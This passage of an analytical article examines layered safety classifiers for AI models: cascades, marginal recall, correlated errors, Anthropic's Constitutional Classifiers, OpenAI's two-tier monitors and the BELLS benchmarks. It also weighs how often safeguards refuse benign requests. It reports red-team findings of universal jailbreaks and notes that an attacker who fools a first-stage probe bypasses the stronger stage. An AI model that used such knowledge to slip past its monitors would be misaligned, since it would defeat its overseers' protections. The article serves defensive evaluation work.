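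A layer adds little protection against attacks in content it does not check. In the same example, the input classifier reads only the user's prompt, so it barely helps against instructions hidden in documents that the model retrieves. Adding it cuts the share of these attacks that gets through from 80% to 76%, but it still blocks legitimate requests.

Adding a backstop can't lower total recall if the first layer's threshold stays fixed. But it may do so if a company caps the total false positive rate, because the two layers then have to share the false positives the cap allows. Zhang and colleagues paired a probe with a slower safety check on requests that combine an image with text, and chose thresholds that kept false positives within 5% on calibration data. On one benchmark with the small model SmolVLM2, the probe alone caught 34.9% of unsafe requests and the safety check alone caught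 10.1%. The pair caught only 20.6% when a flag from either one was enough. Loosening the probe's threshold would have been a better use of the false positives taken up by the much weaker safety check.

### One medical test in both roles

Data on a bowel cancer test illustrate both rules. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from patients in Oxford who had symptoms and took the same test for blood in the stool twice. Ten of them had cancer and 1,299 did not. The first test had 90% recall, like the first layer in the running example, but a false positive rate of about 10%. One in 15 of the patients it flagged had cancer, compared with 1 in 1,171 of the rest.

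| Rule | Cancers flagged, of 10 | People without cancer flagged, of 1,299 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9 | 129 | 6.5% |
| Both tests positive | 8 | 63 | 11.3% |
| Either test positive | 9 | 177 | 4.8% |

Used as a confirming check, the repeat test halved the false positives but missed one cancer that the first test had caught. It added 48 false positives when used as a backstop and found no more cancers, because the one cancer that the first test missed tested negative again. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the expected recall under the either-flags rule would have been 99%. A single missed cancer is very little evidence, and Fanshawe and colleagues stress how uncertain their recall figures are. The rise in false positives is much better established.

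### Marginal recall and marginal precision

Two measures count only what a backstop adds to the first layer. The backstop's own recall and precision don't show this, because it may flag many of the same requests as the first layer.

Marginal recall is the share of all malicious requests that a layer catches and the other layers miss. For a backstop, it equals (1 − r₁)r₂, with r₂ measured on the requests the first layer passed. In the running example, it is 9% at the loose setting and 5% at the strict one. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) derive the same quantity in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* as the fall in successful attacks when a second safeguard is added to the first. They note that it is positive whenever the second safeguard blocks anything the first admits.

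Marginal precision is the share of malicious requests among those that only the added layer flags. At the loose setting it is 9 out of 9,908, or 0.09%, and at the strict setting 5 out of 104, or 4.8%.

These figures can be far below those from a standalone test. Run on all traffic, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 0.9%. When the same classifier is a backstop behind an equally good first layer, its marginal recall is 9% and its marginal precision is 0.09%, both a tenth of the standalone values. The precision of the whole system understates this drop because it includes the first layer's catches. With the loose backstop, it is 0.5%, more than five times the backstop's marginal precision.

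A confirming check has a marginal recall of zero and an undefined marginal precision, because it flags nothing that the first layer hasn't already flagged. A company that ranked candidate classifiers by marginal recall alone would reject every confirming check, including one that raises precision from 0.9% to 46%. The useful figures for a confirming check are the share of false alarms it clears and the share of true catches it clears by mistake, which are 99% and 5% in the example.

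A layer's contribution also depends on which other layers are active. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge (2026)* tested defences for a system that answers questions from a library of building rules in which an attacker has planted false passages. A filter on the retrieved passages contributed 0.435 on the paper's measure when used alone, but only 0.148 when a check on the generated answer was also active. The contribution fell because the filter removed passages that the other check would have rejected anyway.

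### A classifier that uses the first layer's score

Some second classifiers do not fit neatly into either role. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Both scores are log-odds, so zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and a positive number means it is probably harmful.

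Suppose the probe escalates anything scoring above −3 and the system refuses anything with a combined score above 0. These thresholds and the scores below are invented.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 1.3 | refused |
| B | −1 | 3 | 0.8 | refused |
| C | 2 | −4 | −0.7 | answered |
| D | −4 | not run | none | answered |

The classifier is placed as a confirming check, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. It cannot stop exchange D, however harmful, because the probe did not escalate it. The probe's recall at the escalation threshold therefore limits the recall of the whole system. But the system does not follow the both-flag rule, since it refuses A despite a negative score from the classifier on its own, and B despite a negative score from the probe.

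Whether the classifier confirms flags or catches misses depends on the baseline it is compared with. If the baseline is to refuse everything the probe escalates, the classifier can only clear requests, as it does with C, so its marginal recall is zero. If the baseline is the probe working alone and refusing anything above 0, the classifier still clears C but also adds a refusal for B. It then confirms flags in some exchanges and catches misses in others, and its marginal recall may be positive. A figure for marginal recall therefore needs a stated baseline.

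A combined score can do better than either rule because it keeps information that a yes-or-no flag throws away. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, explain the best way to combine flags. Two classifiers give four possible outcomes, each with its own likelihood ratio. For any limit on false positives, a system gets the highest recall by flagging the outcomes with the highest ratios first. If the first layer and the confirming check from the running example both run on all traffic and make independent errors, the outcomes rank as follows.

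| Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the request is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8,550 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Only the second classifier flags | 9.6 | 1 to 1,042 |
| Only the first layer flags | 4.5 | 1 to 2,200 |
| Neither flags | 0.005 | 1 to 1.96 million |

A company that can tolerate very few false alarms blocks only requests in the top row, which is the both-flag rule. One that can tolerate more also blocks the next row, and in effect relies on the second classifier alone. Adding the third row gives the either-flags rule. Scores divide these four groups more finely, so a system can block a request that only one layer flags if that layer's score is high enough.

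Barreno and colleagues prove that both rules are always among the best options when errors are independent. They also construct a case with dependent errors where neither rule is among the best. Both classifiers in that case are better than chance, but an item that only the first flags is more likely to be positive than an item that both flag (likelihood ratios of 3.75 and 3.25). A developer can check for this by running both classifiers on the same labelled requests and counting how often each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs among the malicious requests and among the benign ones.

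## Two-stage classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic and OpenAI both run cascades on live traffic and have published some results. Anthropic reports mainly on cost, refusals and red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards for a reward. OpenAI reports mainly recall on difficult test sets.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In Anthropic's first system, one classifier read the user's prompt, another read the model's answer, and either could stop the exchange, so the system was not a cascade. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described it in 2025 and called it Constitutional Classifiers. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about allowed and forbidden content. Under these rules, for instance, Anthropic's model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

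Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that the model itself would have let through. But they needed about 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made the system less practical to deploy, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Even a refusal rate of 0.38% produces 3,800 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million are malicious, as in the running example, at least 3,700 of those refusals are false alarms, and precision is at most 2.6%.

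Anthropic later found attacks that got past both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older system as a baseline for improvements, and offered red-teamers tens of thousands of dollars to break it. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from an unguarded model. An attack that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

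In 695,000 queries, the red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four were universal and took an average of 27 hours to find. Getting past the classifiers can make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, but another cut it only to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

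### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first change replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. This required no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half the previous rate. Only one was universal, and it took 100 hours to find. The refusal rate on production traffic also fell, from 0.073% for the rebuilt older system to 0.038%. But compute rose by 50%, because a larger model now processed the answers as well as the prompts.

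At their thresholds, both systems refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so they refused a smaller share of production traffic than of the test data. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite with their jailbreak detector, which flagged far more benign prompts from real users than from a curated collection. A false positive rate measured on one collection can therefore be too high or too low for another.

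### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce cost, Cunningham and colleagues next built a two-stage cascade. The first stage, an exchange classifier, read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second stage, which decided whether to refuse each escalated exchange. The second stage was based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third as large and as costly.

If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, it would have refused a tenth of all traffic. In the cascade, a false alarm at the first stage leads only to one run of the second classifier and perhaps a short delay. The whole system refused 0.036% of production traffic, so the second stage refused about 1 in 280 of the exchanges it received.

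Escalation therefore allows a much lower threshold at the first stage. The small classifier could flag 1 exchange in 10 as a first stage, whereas used alone it could have flagged only 1 in 2,800 without exceeding the same refusal rate. At the lower threshold, even a fairly weak classifier can catch most attacks.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this reduction came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute threefold. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as before, and none was universal. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks, but needed considerable effort and automated tools to do so.

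### Probes as a first stage

The first stage used most of the cascade's remaining compute. Running the small classifier on 100 exchanges took as much compute as running the larger one on 33, and the larger one then ran on only 10 of the 100. The first stage thus accounted for 33/43, or 77%, of the total. A first stage that used almost no compute would therefore save far more than escalating fewer exchanges.

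Anthropic had already tested such a first stage in 2025. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared separate classifiers with detectors that reuse the protected model's computations. These detectors included a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the model's activations into a score, and a copy of the model's final layer retrained to recognise harmful requests. All the detectors took only prompts as input and were trained on about 70,000 synthetic examples, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

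The researchers compared the detectors by the area under a ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives more weight to the low rates that matter in deployment. The best probe needed almost no compute and scored between separate classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The retrained layer did about as well as a classifier that needed 25%.

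A probe's performance also depends on how it combines information across a long text. One version averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because averaging can dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. The best version used the highest value of a moving average of the scores along the text.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated the cost of a cascade as follows:

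total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless traffic escalated × cost of second stage

The formula omits harmful traffic because there is so little of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe adds 0.1% to the main model's compute and the second stage uses as much compute as the main model. Escalating 5% of harmless prompts then adds 5.1% in total, compared with 100% for running the second stage on every prompt. In the experiments, both the probe and the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without making detection significantly worse.

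Some of the cascades did slightly better than their second stage alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different errors, so that the first screened out many more would-be false alarms than real attacks. But the red-team prompts in the test came from people attacking other classifiers, so none were designed to fool these detectors. An attacker who learned to fool the first-stage probe would never reach the stronger second stage.

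### The final system

The final Constitutional Classifiers++ system runs a probe while the model writes its answer. A single false spike in the probe's score could cut off a harmless reply, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also gave more weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This weighting heavily penalised confident false alarms without requiring the probe to predict harm from the harmless opening of an answer that turned harmful later.

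On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 when each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. But it flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Two classifiers with the same false positive rate on general conversations can therefore have different false positive rates on scientific ones.

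Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The final system therefore decides on escalated exchanges using a weighted sum of both scores rather than the second stage's score alone.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which normally runs alongside the live service without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

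The compute formula gives nearly the saving that the researchers report. The probe uses almost no compute, so 100 exchanges take about as much as 5.5 runs of the second classifier. The earlier cascade took as much as 43 runs, about eight times more.

| System | Compute, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
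| Older system, rebuilt | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest cost and the fewest vulnerabilities per query, but it refuses more often than the cascade. Its refusal rate is 0.050%, compared with 0.036% for the cascade, a difference of 140 refusals per million exchanges. Some of this difference may come from the traffic, since the systems ran at different times and guarded different models.

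Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the original 0.38%. Relative to the rebuilt older system, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. All of these rates include correct refusals as well as false alarms, so they are only an upper limit on how many harmless requests the system refuses.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the table suggests, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work. If vulnerabilities turned up at random and the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade, red-teamers would have a 48% chance of finding at most one in that many attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt older system, the chance would be about 12%. The figures suggest an improvement over the older system, but they hardly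 distinguish the final system from the cascade.

Before testing the cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight test questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, and gave participants more help with their submissions. These changes may have made the tests harder for the later systems to pass. If so, the table understates the improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

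Vulnerabilities per thousand queries measure how much work it takes to find a method that gets through repeatedly. They also can't substitute for recall, because the system's recall could fall quickly once someone has found and shared such a method.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's cascade starts with a topic classifier. In the version for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, a fast classifier picked out content related to biology. A reasoning model then checked whether the content fell into a forbidden category, such as help with making a biological weapon. The system scanned users' messages, tool call results and the agent's final answers.

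OpenAI published both recall and precision for this version.

| Classifier | What it had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | dangerous assistance among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The precision of 73.7% means that roughly three quarters of the escalated content was about biology, and nearly all of that was presumably legitimate rather than malicious. OpenAI set the threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the lower precision that resulted.

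OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its measured precision reflects a very different mix of examples from live traffic. Assuming that half of the test examples were dangerous, the monitor's recall of 83.8% and precision of 64.7% imply that it flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate should be far lower on ordinary biology questions.

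The product of the two recalls, about 80%, is not a good estimate of the cascade's recall on real attacks. The first recall covers all biology content, and the second covers examples that OpenAI chose because they were hard.

By the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, the monitors also covered cybersecurity. For that release, OpenAI updated its earlier topic classifiers and added others that read the model's activations on the two larger versions, Sol and Terra. Content goes to the reasoning model if any topic classifier flags it. This either-flags rule raises the first tier's recall, and the reasoning model then clears most of the extra false alarms.

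A separate set of activation classifiers monitors higher-risk uses. When one detects that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. If the alarm was false, the answer resumes after only a short delay.

The reasoning model in the second tier is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy by reasoning about it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that such a model can need a lot of time and compute, which is a good reason to run it only on escalated content. A reasoning model is also not necessarily the best second stage, because classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, according to the same report.

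For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the recall of the whole cascade on another set of difficult examples.

| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking prompts as well as answers appears to help much more in biology than in cybersecurity, where overall recall is less than one percentage point above recall on answers alone. This is probably because the two cybersecurity checks miss many of the same cases. OpenAI did not report precision with these figures, so they don't show how many legitimate requests the cascade blocked to reach that recall.

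Red-teaming results again differ from recall on a fixed test. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak with which the model solved 83% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark when blocking was turned off, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

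GPT-6 Astra kept the two-tier design. OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model and its safeguards together. The results show the usual trade-off between recall and false alarms.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards caught a quarter more harmful requests than Sol's but refused almost five times as many benign ones. The likelihood ratio was about 18 for Astra and 66 for Sol, so at a low base rate the precision of Astra's refusals would be about a quarter of Sol's. This may be a good trade if the additional harmful requests Astra caught are dangerous enough. The test counted vague answers as refusals, so a monitor did not block every request recorded as refused.

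SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in one biology benchmark when its system-level classifiers were off. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request in the same benchmark, so on those requests the other layers of defence made up almost entirely for a failure in the model's training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them even without the classifiers.

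### Looking for a topic or for an attack

OpenAI's first stage flags anything about biology or cybersecurity, harmful or not, while Anthropic's screens directly for jailbreak attempts. Recall is easier to measure for a topic classifier. Biology questions are common enough that OpenAI could measure it on a sample resembling production traffic, whereas a similar sample would contain hardly any attacks. A topic classifier may also be harder to evade, because an attacker has to hide the conversation's subject rather than just make it look innocent.

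A topic classifier's drawback is that it escalates nearly all legitimate work in the field. Suppose 4% of a million requests are about biology, including all 100 malicious ones, and the classifier has the recall and precision OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent. It would escalate about 52,000 requests (5.2% of traffic), 96 of them malicious. Anthropic's probe escalates a similar share, 5.5%, so if it also caught 96 attacks, the base rate at the second stage would be about the same in both designs.

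However, the benign requests that the second stage had to clear would be different. Those passed on by a topic classifier are mostly ordinary questions from students, doctors and researchers, so the second stage has to separate dangerous biology from a large amount of legitimate biology. A probe trained to find harm passes on benign requests that already look suspicious. Fewer of these may be about biology, but the ones that are will probably be harder to judge.

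A topic classifier also concentrates the cascade's false alarms on people who work on that topic. If the second stage wrongly blocked 1% of the escalated requests in this example, it would refuse only about 0.05% of all traffic, but a virologist who asked 50 biology questions a day would be wrongly refused about once every two days. Anthropic's design may spread false alarms more widely, but its probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it does not avoid the problem.

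## Measuring what a second layer adds

Before adding a second classifier, a company can test it on all kinds of harmful requests, which measures how well it detects harm in general, or on only those that the other layers let through, which measures what it would add to the system. The two tests can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders, which is the main issue in a dispute over the BELLS benchmark.

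### The BELLS benchmark

BELLS tests supervisors, its name for systems that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs for misuse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) uses it to compare five specialised products with six general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The general-purpose models received no special training, only an instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The test set has 330 harmful, 330 borderline and 330 benign prompts, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions made with known jailbreak techniques.

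The benchmark's score combines three rates:

score = ¼ × recall on direct harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on disguised harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

With these weights, a supervisor that flags everything scores only 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing. The score is a version of balanced accuracy, with recall averaged over direct and disguised prompts, so it also does not depend on the base rate. In the running example, cutting the first layer's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision about ninefold, but its score by only 0.0045. Raising recall by 0.9 percentage points would improve the score just as much.

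All six general models scored higher than all five products. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, while the products ranged from 0.646 to 0.820. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, is itself a general model with an elaborate prompt. Some of the others hardly recognised harm at all unless it came in a jailbreak. LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised harmful prompts but 0.2% of direct ones. (The paper's main results table appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by its breakdown by type of harm. The ranking is unaffected, because the score weights both equally.)

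Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products detect the surface patterns of familiar jailbreaks rather than harm. As further evidence, they note that the products also flag harmless questions written in the form of a jailbreak. They left these questions out of the score because people disagree about how a supervisor should treat them, but they still regard the flags as a failure of understanding.

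### Harmless requests in jailbreak form

A commenter on the researchers' online summary asked why such flags were a problem, since benign users don't use jailbreaks. The commenter cared instead about recall on very harmful questions that the model answers, at a very low false positive rate on real traffic. A detector that recognises only jailbreaks could do well on this measure if the model refuses undisguised requests on its own. The commenter expected such a detector to work mainly against unsophisticated attackers, since more sophisticated ones can find new jailbreaks.

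The researchers replied that some people, such as fiction writers, write convoluted prompts for innocent reasons. A good detector should distinguish an elaborate story that asks for a pancake recipe from one that asks how to make a bomb. They added that existing products miss too many direct requests. Even Llama Guard 4, which specialises in harmful content rather than jailbreaks, caught only 70% of the direct prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while all six general models caught every one.

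How much the fiction writers matter depends on how much harmless traffic looks like a jailbreak, and neither side had a figure for that. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, tested 33 supervisors on prompts that included harmless requests in jailbreak form, labelled as benign. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard had the highest recall on jailbreaks, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in that form.

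Suppose 1 in 1,000 benign requests has the form of a jailbreak. In a million requests, Lakera Guard would flag about 820 of these and the median general model about 140. If the share were 1 in 100,000, Lakera Guard would flag about 8, and the commenter would be right to ignore them. At 1 in 100, it would flag about 8,200, nearly as many as the first layer's total false alarms in the running example. These shares are assumptions, and BELLS-O includes no real deployment traffic from which to measure them. An operator could estimate the share by reading a sample of its own flagged requests.

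### Requests the model already refuses

The disagreement about direct requests depends on whether the model reliably refuses them. If it does, a classifier that also catches them adds nothing, as Karne argued, and a quarter of the BELLS score measures an ability the system doesn't need. If it doesn't, a detector that recognises only jailbreaks will miss many direct requests that the model answers.

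Two supervisors from the 2025 results show how much this matters. Suppose the model answers 10 malicious requests and each supervisor catches the same share of them as it did in the benchmark.

| Supervisor | Recall, direct | Recall, disguised | BELLS score | Caught if all 10 are disguised | Caught if 5 are direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.700 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.839 | 6 | 7 |

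DeepSeek V3, a general model, has a much higher score, but LLM Guard would add more if the protected model refused every direct request. DeepSeek V3 becomes the better choice once direct requests make up more than about a fifth of those that the protected model answers. This comparison is rough because jailbreaks that work on the protected model may be harder or easier to detect than the average one in the benchmark. LLM Guard also failed on prompts in simple encodings, which its average doesn't show.

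There is good evidence that even modest models refuse most undisguised harmful requests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* tested three models on 100 such requests, and no answer reached the top harmfulness score, which the paper requires to count an attack as successful. One automated jailbreak method succeeded on 88% to 99% of the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar gap in Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, which gave harmful answers to 7% of plain requests and 74% of optimised attacks.

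Mariaccia and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them, and the classifications often conflicted with the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than half, often because they answered requests they had classified as harmful. But some of the prompts were disguised or borderline, so these figures don't show how often the models answered plainly harmful requests.

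SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off and found that it rarely refused requests in one biology benchmark. A company that had chosen its classifier assuming the model would refuse direct requests could have had a serious gap in its defences. Companies therefore need to check this assumption for each new version of a model and each area of misuse, which they can do by sending undisguised requests with the classifiers off.

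For a company that has done this, the commenter's measure is better. The BELLS score is more useful to a buyer adding a supervisor to a model whose refusals nobody has tested. That buyer now has better options than in 2025. In BELLS-O, the specialised filter Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of direct harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. The best general model caught 93.5% and took almost four times as long, though the difference in detection was not statistically significant. The complaint that specialised products miss direct requests still applies to some jailbreak detectors, but no longer to the best content filters.

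BELLS-O still differs from the commenter's measure in one way, which is that Waibl and colleagues argue a supervisor need not distinguish jailbreaks that work from those that don't, and should "block anything that could be dangerous". This is reasonable for a product that has to protect many models, and a failed jailbreak may still help a company identify an attacker. But this approach makes recall a poor guide to how many harmful answers the supervisor prevents.

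In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the outcomes were almost the same as with no defence, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A simple filter for unusual text blocked only 295, but these included many that would have succeeded. The filter therefore improved more on the undefended model than the probe did, even though it blocked fewer prompts.

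### Recall on the first layer's misses

The same reasoning applies when the first layer is a classifier instead of the model's own refusals. An attack gets past two layers only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × second classifier's miss rate on what the first missed

In the running example, the first layer misses 10 of 100 malicious requests. A backstop that catches 90% of those adds 9 catches and lowers the joint miss rate to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A backstop that catches only 20% of them adds 2 catches and lowers it to 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. At a 1% false positive rate, either backstop flags about 9,900 additional benign requests, which is 1,100 false alarms per additional catch in the first case and about 4,950 in the second.

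A standalone test might not reveal the difference. The weaker backstop could catch 88 of the 90 malicious requests that the first layer also catches, and 2 of the 10 that it misses. Its recall on all malicious requests would then be 90%, the same as that of a backstop that catches 9 of those 10.

Alotaibi and Ahmed use a formula that expresses this overlap as a correlation. If m₁ and m₂ are the two layers' standalone miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

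joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When ρ is 0, the two layers' misses are independent. If both layers have a 10% miss rate, the second catches 0.9 × (1 − ρ) of what the first missed, which falls to zero when ρ is 1 because both layers then miss exactly the same requests.

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate | Additional catches, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 7.2 |
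| 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6 |
| 0.78 | 8.0% | 2 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

Even a moderate error correlation of 0.4 reduces what the second layer adds to little more than half of what independence would predict, and makes the joint miss rate almost five times as high. The second layer still adds something at any correlation below 1, so correlated errors are a reason to lower the estimate of its value, but only sometimes a reason to reject it.

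### How far real layers overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that determine whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were judges, which are language models that read the proposed action and give a verdict. The test included 560 actions that a check should block.

One judge missed 59 of them. Yang's counts show how many of those 59 each of two possible second layers would have caught.

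| Second layer | Standalone recall | Caught, of the first judge's 59 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 86.6% | 52 (88%) |
| Another judge | 89.5% | 30 (51%) |

On its own, the second judge was slightly better than the rules, but it added far less to the first judge because the two judges tended to miss the same actions. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43, compared with close to zero between the misses of the rules and the first judge.

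A judge based on a DeepSeek model shared misses with judges from other companies about as much as judges from a single company did with one another. A company that buys its second classifier from a different supplier may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its standalone miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Almost all the newly blocked actions were ones every judge already caught.

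Some of the results depend on what counts as a catch. A judge could ask for human review instead of blocking an action, and one based on GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. This judge missed 1.4% of them if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The lower figure applies only if someone reviews the escalated actions, so a layer that mostly escalates may add nothing to a system without reviewers.

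The fixed rules Yang tested missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in areas they were not written for, so Yang's result does not mean that fixed rules are generally a good second layer. Independent errors are of limited use if the layer makes too many of them. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. Text rules would probably do worse against people who rephrase their requests to a chatbot.

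Evidence from a type of system that has been deployed supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's probe with two external classifiers, which read only the text. They removed refusals from their red-team data, so the test largely measures recall on attacks that the model answered. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the test comes close to what the BELLS commenter asked for.

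The probe and the larger external classifier together let through the fewest attacks, and their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Combining the two external classifiers used more compute but brought only a modest improvement. All three learned from the same pool of examples, so the probe's different errors probably came from its input.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so this bias probably explains little of the gain. The correlations are between scores on attacks in general, so they don't directly show how often two classifiers miss the same attack.

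### Why layers share errors

Two layers may miss the same requests because they work the same way, or because some requests are hard for any detector. Using a different type of classifier can help with the first cause but much less with the second.

Yang tried to separate the difficulty of an action from the similarity of the judges by measuring how often other layers failed on the same action. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure it and how review was counted. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and found that how easily the undefended model produced each harmful answer explained 71% of the association between most pairs. On the more strongly aligned Llama 2, it explained 34%. A correlation between two classifiers therefore doesn't measure their similarity alone.

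In the same study, an additional layer sometimes added little. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete systems, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its better member alone. A stack of six safeguards did help, but less than expected from testing the six separately. Attacks succeeded against the stack 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard and an estimate of 47% based on the separate tests.

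False alarms also rose by more than expected from testing the safeguards separately. In separate tests of seven safeguards, 60% of a set of benign prompts drew a refusal from at least one, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model answered it, and the combination caused refusals that no single safeguard had caused. These are small, older models, and the benign prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The interactions are still a good reason to test the assembled system, which Yang also recommends.

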